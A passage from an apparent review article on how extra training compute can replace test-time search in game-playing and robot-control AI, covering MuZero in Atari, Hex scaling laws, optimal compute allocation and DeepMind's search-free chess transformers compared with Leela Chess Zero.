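The MuZero team also trained the same kind of network on Ms Pacman without search, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow. This version matched R2D2, the best earlier Atari program, but learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. (On the full benchmark, MuZero scored 243,401 in Ms Pacman and R2D2 scored 42,282.) In another test, the team gave MuZero only six simulations per action in training, too few to try each of the eight possible actions once. It still learned to play well, although more simulations gave better results.

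A policy can replace search only in situations like those it trained on. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the game's real simulator helped, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

### Why extra search adds so little in Atari

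Guei and colleagues' Pong program scored about the same with any number of simulations because it already played almost perfectly. Near-perfect play can't explain the results in every game, though. Their Breakout program had room to improve, averaging 359 points in self-play against 864 for DeepMind's, but its results got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Their Ms Pacman program followed the same pattern.

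Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was too inaccurate for deep search in Atari. Guei and colleagues offer one reason Go tolerates model errors better. In Go, the value estimates for imagined positions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over many of them, as MCTS does, reduced the error. In Pong, the estimates were off in a consistent direction, so averaging made no difference.

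To test whether model error was the cause, Hamrick and colleagues let MuZero search in the real simulator. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the standard agent's when MuZero searched with its learned model, and about 2 points above it when MuZero used the simulator. Model error therefore explains why very long searches do harm, but even a perfect model added little in most of these environments. The exception was Ms Pacman, where the score more than doubled. Some of that gain came from hidden information, because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible and the screen does not show this.

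The value function is another weak point. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy, performance collapsed even with the real simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions and taking the one with the highest value was substantially worse than playing from the policy. This is probably because the network had rarely trained on positions that follow from actions its policy avoids, so its value estimates for them were poor.

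The remaining explanation is that the tasks are mostly reactive. MuZero chooses an Atari action every four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the five steps it is trained to predict cover a third of a second of play. A network can learn to react well over such a short span. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular benchmarks, perhaps even Sokoban, do not really test planning, and only Acrobot and Go gained strongly from search at test time. The reactive explanation fits the small median gain with a perfect model better than the other two do, but Ms Pacman suggests that some Atari games would reward better planning. Settling this would require running the simulator test on all 57 games without giving the search hidden information.

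### Planning at run time in robot control

Simulated robots have become the main test of the same question. TD-MPC2, a widely used controller, plans at every step. It samples many short action sequences, predicts their results with a learned model, refines the best ones and carries out the first action. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) counts about 9,200 predicted states per action. It treats TD-MPC2's advantage over Dreamer, a family of agents that use a model only in training, as evidence that planning at run time helps.

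Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, found another reason for part of TD-MPC2's dependence on planning. TD-MPC2's policy learns from the planner's experience, but it is trained to choose the actions with the highest estimated value rather than the planner's actions. In Hamrick and colleagues' terms, search picks the training actions but doesn't set the targets. The policy was about as good as the planner at making a two-legged walker run, but it fell far behind on harder tasks, such as making a humanoid or a dog run.

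Wang and colleagues changed the training target so that their policy p learns to reduce KL(π, p), its distance from the planner's distribution over actions, π. The policy then performed nearly as well as the planner on the 28 tasks of a standard control benchmark, so a robot that needs quick reactions could run it without planning. On the seven hardest tasks, the new method needed 90,000 steps of experience to reach a good score, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000. The gap between policy and planner had come largely from the training method, so such a gap is a poor measure of how much planning a task needs.

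Wang and colleagues also found that guiding TD-MPC2's planner with the better policy did not improve results. Results improved when they used the policy to train the value function, which the planner uses at the end of each imagined sequence. Newer controllers use the policy in both ways. The one in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), for example, penalises the policy for actions that the stored planner distribution makes unlikely, and still plans at run time.

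A program trained by imitation can also fail to learn most of what its teacher adds. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) added a tactical module to AlphaZero-style training in Gomoku and Go, and measured how often the programs answered threats that required a response. They almost always did with the module running. With it switched off after 40 rounds of training, they answered 26% of these threats in Gomoku and 34% in Go, compared with 14% and less than 1% for programs trained without the module. About six-sevenths of the improvement in Gomoku and two-thirds in Go therefore still depended on the module at run time. Longer training might have moved more of it into the weights.

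*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested planning with Cosmos Policy, a robot controller built on a video model, in a simulated kitchen. In each of 263 situations, the controller proposed eight candidate actions and the researchers played out every one. Choosing by the controller's own value estimates gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random. Choosing with knowledge of how each candidate had turned out gained only 1.40 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

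In 82% of the situations, all eight candidates led to the same outcome, so the choice between them made no difference. In 20 of the rest, one candidate succeeded in both trials and another failed in both, but about 15 such cases would be expected by chance. A ceiling on scores is an unlikely explanation, since the controller succeeds in only 67.1% of episodes on the official benchmark. The audit covers one controller in one simulator, and each candidate controlled only the next 16 steps before the usual policy took over.

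Liu and colleagues also found a simulator bug that silently corrupted the robot's camera images in 0.67% of episodes when the policy acted directly and in up to 65% in a setup that planned heavily. They ran the selection test on images they had checked. In a paired test of the policy acting directly, fixing the bug turned three failures into successes and no successes into failures, so a study that missed it would probably have underestimated planning.

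## Hex: the measured exchange rate between training and search

The board game Hex is a good place to measure how much search training can replace, because search improves play a great deal, many networks can be trained on a modest budget, and perfect play is known on small boards. In Atari and robot control, search often adds so little that extra training has almost nothing to replace. Search adds a great deal in Go, but few researchers can afford to train dozens of Go networks of different sizes, and nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex, varied how much they searched, and found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute.

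### A game with a known ceiling

In Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Each player owns one pair of opposite sides, and the first to join them with an unbroken chain wins. A full board always contains a winning chain for one player, so the game cannot end in a draw. The rules work on a board of any size, so researchers can make the game harder step by step by enlarging the board, without changing anything else.

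Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The program MoHex can play perfectly on all of them, so Jones set perfect play at 0 Elo and rated learned players by how far below that they fell.

The models differed in network size and training time. Jones also saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. Each snapshot is a usable player that has had less training compute than the finished model, so one training run supplies many points on the curve. During training, every program searched 64 nodes (simulations) per move. After training, Jones varied the search from 1 node, which amounts to playing from the raw network, to 512.

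With search held at 64 nodes, Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until they reached perfect play. Ten times the compute added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling, close to the 130 that Brown's estimate for Go assumes. Adding one cell to each side of the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by about 118,000. With training compute fixed, each step up in board size lowers the rating by about 420 points (500 × log₁₀ 7). The study's main point was that this pattern is regular enough for runs on small boards to predict the results of runs on larger boards, which need far more compute.

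### Ten times the training, a fifteenth of the search

The exchange rate comes from pairs of training and test-time budgets that reach the same rating. On logarithmic scales, the pairs for each rating lie close to a straight line. Each tenfold increase in training compute lets the player reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move, until the search is down to a single node.

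The same numbers give the value of search. If 15 times the search is worth the 500 points that ten times the training buys, then ten times the search is worth 500/log₁₀ 15, or about 425 points, and a doubling is worth about 128. Below the ceiling, a player's rating is therefore roughly

500·log₁₀ T + 425·log₁₀ I + constant,

where T is the training compute, I is the compute per move, and the constant depends on the size of the board.

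Suppose a program uses 512 units of compute per move and its developers want the same strength from one unit. Each 15-fold cut in compute per move requires ten times the training compute. Since 512 is about 15^2.3, the program needs 10^2.3, or about 200, times more training compute. The rating formula gives the same answer, because cutting the search lowers the rating by 425 × 2.71 ≈ 1,150 points and training 200 times more raises it by 500 × 2.3 ≈ 1,150. Making up for a 64-fold cut takes about 34 times the training compute.

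Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that ratings in Jones's data eventually level off as search grows. More search can't bring a weak network to any given strength, so the straight lines hold only over a range of budgets. Fogelson and colleagues also say that researchers still lack a general law for the joint effect of training and inference compute; the formula above summarizes results from Hex alone.

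At Jones's rate, ten times as much search is equivalent to about 0.85 orders of magnitude more training compute. This is within the range of 0.5 to 1 given for language models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which cites Jones.

### Nodes and compute are different budgets

The 512 in the example is a ratio of compute, and it is also a ratio of nodes only if the network stays the same size. Compute per move is the number of nodes multiplied by the compute for one forward pass. A developer with a larger training budget should usually train a larger network, which increases the compute per node.

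In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five stones on a board whose quadrants rotate. They repeated every configuration six times and rated pools of 1,326 and 714 agents. In both games, the best network size for a given amount of training compute grew as roughly the 0.62 power of that compute, so the best network is about four times as large when there is ten times the compute.

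If Hex follows the same rule, 200 times the training goes with a network about 27 times larger. Cutting compute per move by a factor of 512 would then require cutting nodes by a factor of about 14,000, which is impossible for a search that starts with 512. Going from 512 nodes to one would take only about 32 times the training, but the remaining forward pass would use nearly nine times as much compute as before, so compute per move would fall by a factor of about 60. Training 200 times as much replaces a 512-fold cut in nodes only if the network trains for longer without growing.

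Neumann and Gros also tested this effect directly on Connect Four. They gave fully trained agents of every size the same compute per move, so the smallest networks could run up to about a hundred times as many search steps as the largest. Strength rose with network size until the networks were so large that they could run only a few steps. The trend continued to larger sizes when all agents had more compute per move. The same tradeoff applies to language models that generate several answers and keep the best. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), a model half the size gets twice as many attempts with the same inference compute.

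If the rule for Connect Four and Pentago also held for Go, chess and shogi, the networks of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been up to a hundred times too small for their training compute. Neumann and Gros warn that it may not hold, because those games are much bigger and the programs used a different kind of network. They add that a small network has an advantage when thinking time is short.

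### The cheapest split

A system that will make N decisions uses T + N·I units of compute in total. Among systems of equal strength, Jones's rate gives

I = k·T^(−a), with a = log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18,

where k is a constant that depends on the strength required. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

1 − a·N·k·T^(−a−1) = 0.

Multiplying by T, and writing I again for k·T^(−a), gives

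T = a·N·I.

Total compute is lowest when training uses 1.18 times as much compute as all the system's decisions together, or about 54% of the total. Training 1% more reduces search compute by 1.18%, which lowers the total as long as search compute is larger than training compute divided by 1.18. Past that point, more training raises the total. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of decisions, so a system that will make a thousand times as many decisions should have more training and shorter searches, with total training and search compute still about equal.

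As an example, a Hex program might be trained with as much compute as 10⁹ network evaluations and be strong enough when it searches 64 nodes a move. The table shows how to reach the same strength with the least compute, measured in network evaluations. It assumes that the network stays the same size, so that the number of nodes measures compute, and that the search stays within the 1 to 512 nodes that Jones tested.

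| Decisions | Training | Nodes per decision | All searches together | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 512 | 5.1 × 10⁵ | 99.7% |
| 1 million | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 259 | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 54% |
| 1 billion | 7.3 × 10⁹ | 6 | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 54% |
| 1 trillion | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 3% |

With a billion decisions to make, the program should train about seven times longer and search a tenth as much, which cuts its total compute nearly fivefold. With a million decisions, it should train a third as long and search four times as much, which cuts total compute by about half.

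The rule of equal spending on training and search fails in the top and bottom rows. The formula gives a search of nearly 11,000 nodes for a thousand decisions, and about a seventh of a network evaluation for a trillion. In each case the program has to stop at the end of the range, so either training or search takes most of the compute. In this example, equal spending is right from about 280,000 decisions to about 29 billion, a range of five orders of magnitude.

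### Erdil's rule and the span of the trade

Ege Erdil derived the general version for language models in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. If β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the split that uses the least total compute gives training a share of α/(α + β). For Hex, α = 1.18 and β = 1, so training's share is again 54%. If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces one of inference compute, a lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and get the same quality with 20 units instead of 101.

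The result is not very sensitive to the exchange rate. One bill would be more than ten times the other only if α/β were below 0.1 or above 10, and none of the techniques that Erdil reviewed comes near either value. The rate also needs to hold only near the split that the lab has chosen. Erdil used the rule to explain why OpenAI's bills for training and for running its models were nearly the same, an apparent coincidence. OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while training a model took about 10 trillion tokens, each costing roughly three times as much.

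Erdil adds two qualifications that also apply to games. A developer has to choose T before anyone knows how many decisions people will want from the system. Compute gets cheaper over time, which favours leaving some of the work until run time.

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates the range over which several techniques can trade one kind of compute for the other, counting only the region where the marginal exchange rate is better than 6 to 1. For MCTS, the range is about 1.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 40, in both training and inference compute. It shrinks suddenly as a program approaches perfect play, since search can't improve a player that already makes no mistakes. The estimate for a Hex network that grows with its budget, 32 times the training for 60 times less compute at run time, is similar at 1.5 and 1.8 orders of magnitude.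 The agreement may be luck, because the rule for network growth comes from other games.

Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations of techniques to extend the range to two or three orders of magnitude at most. Their rule of thumb for N is that a single inference usually takes about the square root of the training compute. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about as much compute as a trillion forward passes, so a GPT-3 that would produce only a few billion tokens in its lifetime would have had more training than its use justified.

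The derivation treats *a* as constant, but it may not be. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a solvable model that splits a fixed budget between training samples and repeated attempts at run time. When better training also makes each extra attempt more useful, as it may have done in AlphaGo Zero, the best split moves towards training, until that effect levels off.

Epoch AI argues in a later article that if training and inference compute can replace each other at a steady rate, a lab that doubles both will more than double its output. The lab can run more copies of the model, and the model needs less compute per answer. At the Hex rate, doubling both budgets would give 2 × 2^1.18, or about 4.5 times as many decisions of the same quality. Epoch AI expects this to hold for only a limited number of doublings, since every answer needs some minimum amount of compute.

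### Why training costs so much more than one search

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves over the whole distribution of positions that might come up.

This accounts for the difference in absolute compute. In the example above, 200 times the training means about 2 × 10¹¹ extra network evaluations and saves 511 evaluations per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 390 million moves. For a single game of Hex, searching takes far less compute, as Jones had first supposed. The explanation does not account for why ten times the training should replace 15 times the search, instead of two or a thousand times.

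Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position came up in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago. The frequency of the nth most common position was proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a language. A few opening positions appear very often, while most positions appear only once. Random play produces nearly the same curve, so the law comes mainly from how a game branches and much less from strategy.

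The networks learned positions roughly in order of frequency. On Connect Four, the error in the network's value estimates was lowest for the most common positions and rose steadily as positions became rarer. Larger networks had lower errors, including when measured against a solver's exact values. Extra training compute therefore goes increasingly to positions that any one game is unlikely to reach, whereas a search uses all its compute on the current position.

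The common positions are also the hardest to solve by search, because a position near the start has a vast tree of continuations below it. Neumann and Gros timed a conventional solver and found that its solving time fell exponentially with a position's frequency rank. The network is most accurate where search takes a lot of computation, and least accurate on rare late positions, where even a crude search can find the best move. This would help explain why a short search adds so much to a trained network.

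### The random-number model

Jones also noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time, and offered a toy model that gives exactly this result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it holds the highest one with probability 2/3. In general, a player with compute C₁ beats one with C₂ with probability

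C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

In this model, a player's compute sets how many strategies it can choose from, and the player with the best strategy wins. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence and wanted to see whether it held in other games. Fogelson and colleagues describe an equivalent model in which each player holds a number of lottery tickets equal to its strength and a single draw decides the game. They credit this model to the philosopher Toby Ord.

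If player i has strength γᵢ, its expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ), and its Elo rating is 400·log₁₀ γᵢ plus a constant. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength is a power of compute, γ ∝ C^α, where α is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. The random-number model requires α = 1, or 400 points. Jones's 500 points give α = 1.25, and Neumann and Gros estimate it at roughly 1.3 from the Hex data. A player with twice its opponent's compute should then win about 70% of games, so the two-thirds rule was slightly off even for Hex.

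The other games are much further from it.

| | Hex | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength as a power of training compute | about 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Elo for ten times the training compute | about 500 | 220 | 220 |
| Expected score with twice the training compute | 70% | 59% | 59% |
| Strength as a power of network size | | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Best network size as a power of compute | | 0.62 | 0.63 |

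Connect Four and Pentago have almost identical exponents, even though Connect Four allows at most 7 moves a turn and Pentago up to 288. Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games might share one set of exponents. Hex has different exponents, evidently because it belongs to a different class or because the networks differed. Neumann and Gros varied only the width of theirs, while Jones increased depth and width together. Neumann and Gros also say that tuning the program's settings, which they deliberately left at their defaults, could change the numbers.

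The exchange rate depends on this slope, because a is the Elo gain from ten times the training divided by the Elo gain from ten times the search. If search were worth the same 425 points in Connect Four as in Hex, a would be 220/425, or about 0.52. Replacing a 512-fold search would then take around 170,000 times the training instead of 200 times, and the system with the lowest total compute would use a third of it for training. The training needed to replace search entirely is far more sensitive to the exchange rate than the split that minimizes total compute.

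### Where bigger networks play worse

More training does not strengthen play in every two-player game in these studies. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Checkers and on Oware, a West African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Ratings rose with network size, as in Connect Four, but fell beyond a certain size. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

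In both games, players remove pieces until one side has none left, so many games pass through the same few nearly empty boards. These late positions are among the most frequent in the training data, which doesn't happen in Connect Four or Pentago, where pieces only accumulate. In Oware, the share of late-game positions jumps from zero to more than 80% beyond roughly the hundredth most common position. Larger networks evaluated these late positions better but opening positions worse. The largest network's error on opening positions fell early in training, levelled off and then rose.

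Learning late positions while forgetting openings hurts a program that searches, since search can solve late positions by itself. Neumann and Gros suspect that the network forgets the openings because the values it learns for them keep shifting during training, while the values of nearly finished games stay fixed. They measured the forgetting directly, but its cause is a hypothesis. Leaving late positions out of the training data did not fix the problem. In Checkers the evidence is weaker because the change from early to late positions is gradual. Past the turning point, the exchange rate between size and search has no useful meaning, because a larger network would need more search to play as well as a smaller one.

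### A different algorithm, and a harder game

Jones measured one game, on boards small enough for a solver, with one type of network and one training algorithm that always searched 64 nodes. People usually play Hex on 11×11 boards or larger, where perfect play is out of reach and so can't mark the top of the scale.

The choice of algorithm matters a good deal, as Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. Like QZero in Go, their program trains without tree search. A single network estimates the value V(s) of a position for the player to move. Training moves that estimate towards

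max over moves a of [R(s, a) − V(s′)],

where s′ is the position after the move and R is the result if the move ends the game. To play, the program evaluates every position one move ahead and takes the best. On 7×7 Hex that is at most 49 network evaluations, and on Connect Four at most 7.

They compared this program with their own AlphaZero, giving both the same number of training positions and weight updates, and the same network apart from AlphaZero's extra policy output. On 7×7 Hex, the simpler program used a tenth of the compute per move and won about 69% of its games against AlphaZero running 512 simulations a move. On Connect Four it narrowly lost, scoring about 45%. Its training also used less compute, because AlphaZero searched during self-play.

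This shifts the whole trade-off curve. Jones's rate describes how training and search compute replace each other in AlphaZero, and another algorithm can need less of both. Boige and colleagues compared their AlphaZero with an independent version on Connect Four to check that it was not unusually weak, and the two were similar, but they have no such check for Hex.

The advantage did not extend to larger games. On Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-move player lost to MiniZero, an open-source AlphaZero that ran 200 simulations a move. Boige and colleagues attribute this to the way a one-move look-ahead spreads its compute evenly over all legal moves, while a tree search can concentrate on the promising ones. Their network, trained without search, did produce better value estimates than MiniZero's, since MiniZero played better when its 200-simulation search used them.

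A chess program can be much weaker without search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program with 6.3 million parameters that learned from random weights in two and a half days on eight GPUs. Rated against versions of Stockfish, it reached 3,251 Elo when it searched 100,000 times per move and 1,658 without search.

The Hex results give two estimates of how much more training the raw network would need to close this 1,593-point gap. If each tenfold increase in training adds 500 points, it would need about 1,500 times the training. If each tenfold increase in training replaces a 15-fold increase in search, it would need about 18,000 times. The estimates differ because ten times the search adds only about 320 points to this chess program on average, compared with 425 in Hex. Both assume that each tenfold increase in training keeps giving the same benefit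 for three or four orders of magnitude beyond anything the project trained. But the program's ratings had already begun to level off, and its developers expect only modest gains from longer training with the same recipe. They propose testing larger networks and deeper search during self-play next.

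## Chess: networks trained to imitate a search engine

AlphaZero and its relatives learn from their own searches, which improve along with the network. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used a fixed engine, Stockfish 16, to score billions of chess moves, and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to reproduce the scores. The transformers do not search as Stockfish does, so their strength measures how much of a search engine's ability to evaluate moves a network can learn.

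### ChessBench and its three targets

The positions came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position, about 29 moves per position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. The researchers released the dataset as ChessBench.

Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of c centipawns into a win percentage,

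100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208·c)),

which gives 59% for a lead of one pawn and 75% for a lead of three. They split the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin, which worked slightly better than training it to output the percentage as a single number.

They tried three training targets, each of which leads to a different way of choosing moves.

- Action values. The input is a position and one legal move, and the target is Stockfish's win percentage for that move. To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and takes the one with the highest expected percentage.
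- State values. The input is a position alone, and the target is its win percentage. To play, the program runs the network on every position one move ahead and takes the one that is worst for the opponent.
- Behavioural cloning. The input is a position, and the target is the move Stockfish rated best. To play, the program runs the network once and takes the likeliest move.

All the large models predict action values, so they evaluate every legal move before choosing one. They never process a position after the opponent's reply, so they must estimate the consequences of each move from the current board.

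The advantage of training on action values seems to come from having more training examples. With small networks of 9 million parameters and the same million games, the action-value player finished 492 Elo points above behavioural cloning and the state-value player 257 points above it. But a game supplies about 30 times as many scored moves as positions. When Ruoss and colleagues trained each network on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players were about level, at 252 and 264 points above behavioural cloning.

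They suspect that behavioural cloning lagged because its labels record only the best move, not how good the other moves were. AlphaZero's training targets keep some of that information, since the search spreads its visits over several moves. The cloned player also gets one network evaluation per move while the other players get about 30, and the test did not isolate the effect of this difference.

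Removing duplicate positions from the training data also raised the share of chess puzzles that a small network solved, from 50% to 83%. With duplicates left in, positions appear in training as often as they occur in real games, so common openings take up much of the training. Self-play in Connect Four has the same skew towards frequent positions.

### How close the student came

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero and has improved on it. They also gave most of the players 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

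| Player | Computation per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | about 30 evaluations | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M parameters | about 30 evaluations | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270M parameters | about 30 evaluations | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1 evaluation | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | about 30 evaluations | 1992 | 82.0% |
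| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 1 evaluation | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | about 30 evaluations | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer finished 412 Elo points below its teacher, so it should score about 9% in a match between them. The size of this amortisation gap depends on the search used for comparison. In the last row of the table, Stockfish has about the same thinking time as the teacher but can spend it on the promising moves, and the transformer is 636 points below it.

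Larger networks came closer to matching the teacher, but the gains were shrinking. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling to 270 million added another 40, which is not much more than the margin of error. At 40 points per doubling, the network would have to be more than a thousand times larger to match the teacher. Giving Stockfish half a second to label each move instead of 50 milliseconds left a small network's puzzle accuracy about the same. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach, and could not tell whether closing the gap would take more scale or a different kind of network.

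Memorisation does not explain the results. The researchers drew their test positions from 1,000 games played in a different month from the training games. Of these positions, 14.7% also appear in the training data, almost all from the first few moves. The researchers kept them so that the test would resemble real games. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training data. But the networks do depend on positions resembling the ones they trained on. The 9M network's Lichess rating dropped from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start of the game.

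Puzzle scores are a poor guide to strength in games. The 270M transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but was 171 points weaker in the tournament. Leela's policy scored 7 percentage points lower than the transformer on puzzles but matched it in games. A puzzle has one clearly winning line, while winning a game also depends on gaining small positional advantages and avoiding a single bad mistake over 40 or more moves.

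The savings in compute were modest too. On one of Google's AI chips, the 270M transformer took 57 milliseconds per position, compared with 293 for AlphaZero and 116 for Leela, each using 400 simulations. The transformer therefore took about half as long as Leela but was rated 559 points lower. For networks of this kind, a short search guided by a well-designed network was a much better use of computation than a very large network without search.

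Leela's value network, evaluating about 30 positions, came within 52 Elo points of AlphaZero running 400 simulations, so better training and design had made up for most of a 13-fold difference in search. Search still added 566 points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's, compared with 2,130 in Go, where the search was much longer.

### The argument over "grandmaster level"

The first version of the study was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, and most of the argument about it concerned the phrase "Grandmaster-Level". That claim was based on a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, which the 270M network reached in 174 games against people. In another 228 games, nearly all against other programs, it reached 2299. Ruoss and colleagues tied their tournament scale to that second rating, so the same number appears in the table. The difference is 596 points, which would give the higher-rated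 player an expected score of 97% if the two ratings were on the same scale.

Ruoss and colleagues give several possible reasons. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes benefit when the network fails to finish a won position. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the ratings of the two groups may have drifted apart. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably. The games support this last reason. Strong players who reviewed them described an aggressive style with many sacrifices, and when the network lost to a program, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder that the opponent refuted.

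A blitz rating is also not enough to establish grandmaster strength. The grandmaster title requires a FIDE rating of 2500, earned in games that last hours, and Lichess ratings usually run higher than FIDE ratings. Blitz players have only a few minutes for a whole game. A person plays better with more time, but a network that evaluates each legal move once does not, so a slower game would favour the human. Nobody tested the network in slower games. Ruoss and colleagues wrote in the final version that the claim of grandmaster strength holds only against people, and the published ratings support it only for blitz.

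The player also used some search. The network scores fast and slow wins alike, so when its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers checked with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, let it choose among them. This affected only positions the network was already winning, but some of its wins, and the rating based on them, depended on a search engine.

The rating of 2299 is more useful than 2895 for judging how much search a network can replace, because it is on a scale that covers engines with and without search.

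The Leela project objected that its own networks were already better. In Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (February 2024), a project member tested them on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800, choosing moves by the same value method. The newest networks solved clearly more puzzles than DeepMind's 270M transformer. The latest one, BT4, also did better with a single policy evaluation than the transformer did by evaluating every legal move. The comparison covers only puzzles, which don't track playing strength very well, but DeepMind included Leela in the tournament in the final version of its study and accepted that Leela's networks are stronger without search.

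### What a better design was worth

Leela's developers had spent two years on the design of the network. Their older networks, like AlphaZero's, were convolutional, so each layer combined information only from neighbouring squares. Information from one corner of the board had to pass through at least seven layers to reach the opposite corner, a distance a queen can cover in one move. In a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares, every square can draw on every other square in a single layer.

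A plain transformer was only slightly better. Its main problem was deciding which squares should exchange information. Transformers for language usually weaken the connection between distant tokens, which doesn't suit chess, where a bishop on a long diagonal matters more than an adjacent empty square. The developers first added a learned number for each pair of squares, which made the network play as if it were 50% larger. They then had the network compute those numbers from the position itself, so that connections could weaken when pawns block the board. This improved play by as much as another 50% increase in size.

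Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* gives the ratings of successive networks playing from the policy alone.

| Network | Date | Parameters | Billions of operations per evaluation | Policy Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolutional) | December 2021 | 194.5M | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 (first transformer) | August 2022 | 92M | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82M | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5M | 4.2 | +179 |
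| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3M | 7.6 | +270 |

BT4 gained 270 points over T78 with 39% less computation per evaluation.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, rated similar networks, called Chessformers, on the ChessBench scale. One with 243 million parameters reached 2347 from a single policy evaluation, slightly above DeepMind's 270M transformer, with about 1/30 of the computation per move. The advantage was larger for small networks. A Chessformer with 6 million parameters reached 2105 with one evaluation, about 100 points above DeepMind's 9M transformer, with 1/66 of the computation per move.

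*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results without search published so far. Its strongest network, Leela-CF, is the same size as BT4 and uses the same compute per evaluation.

| Player | Moves evaluated | Billions of operations per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, value | every legal move | 152 | 2466 |
| Leela-CF, policy | one evaluation | 7.6 | 2374 |
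| DeepMind's 270M transformer | every legal move | 427 | 2299 |
| Leela's convolutional network, value | every legal move | 249 | 2168 |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy | one evaluation | 12.5 | 2096 |

The value player's 2466 is the highest rating on this scale for a player that looks no further than its own next move. It is almost the same as the 2470 that AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations, although the two played in separate tournaments, linked only by the rating of the 270M transformer. The best rating with a single evaluation is 2374. The margins of error are about 36 points either way, so Leela-CF's policy is probably, but not certainly, stronger than the 270M transformer.

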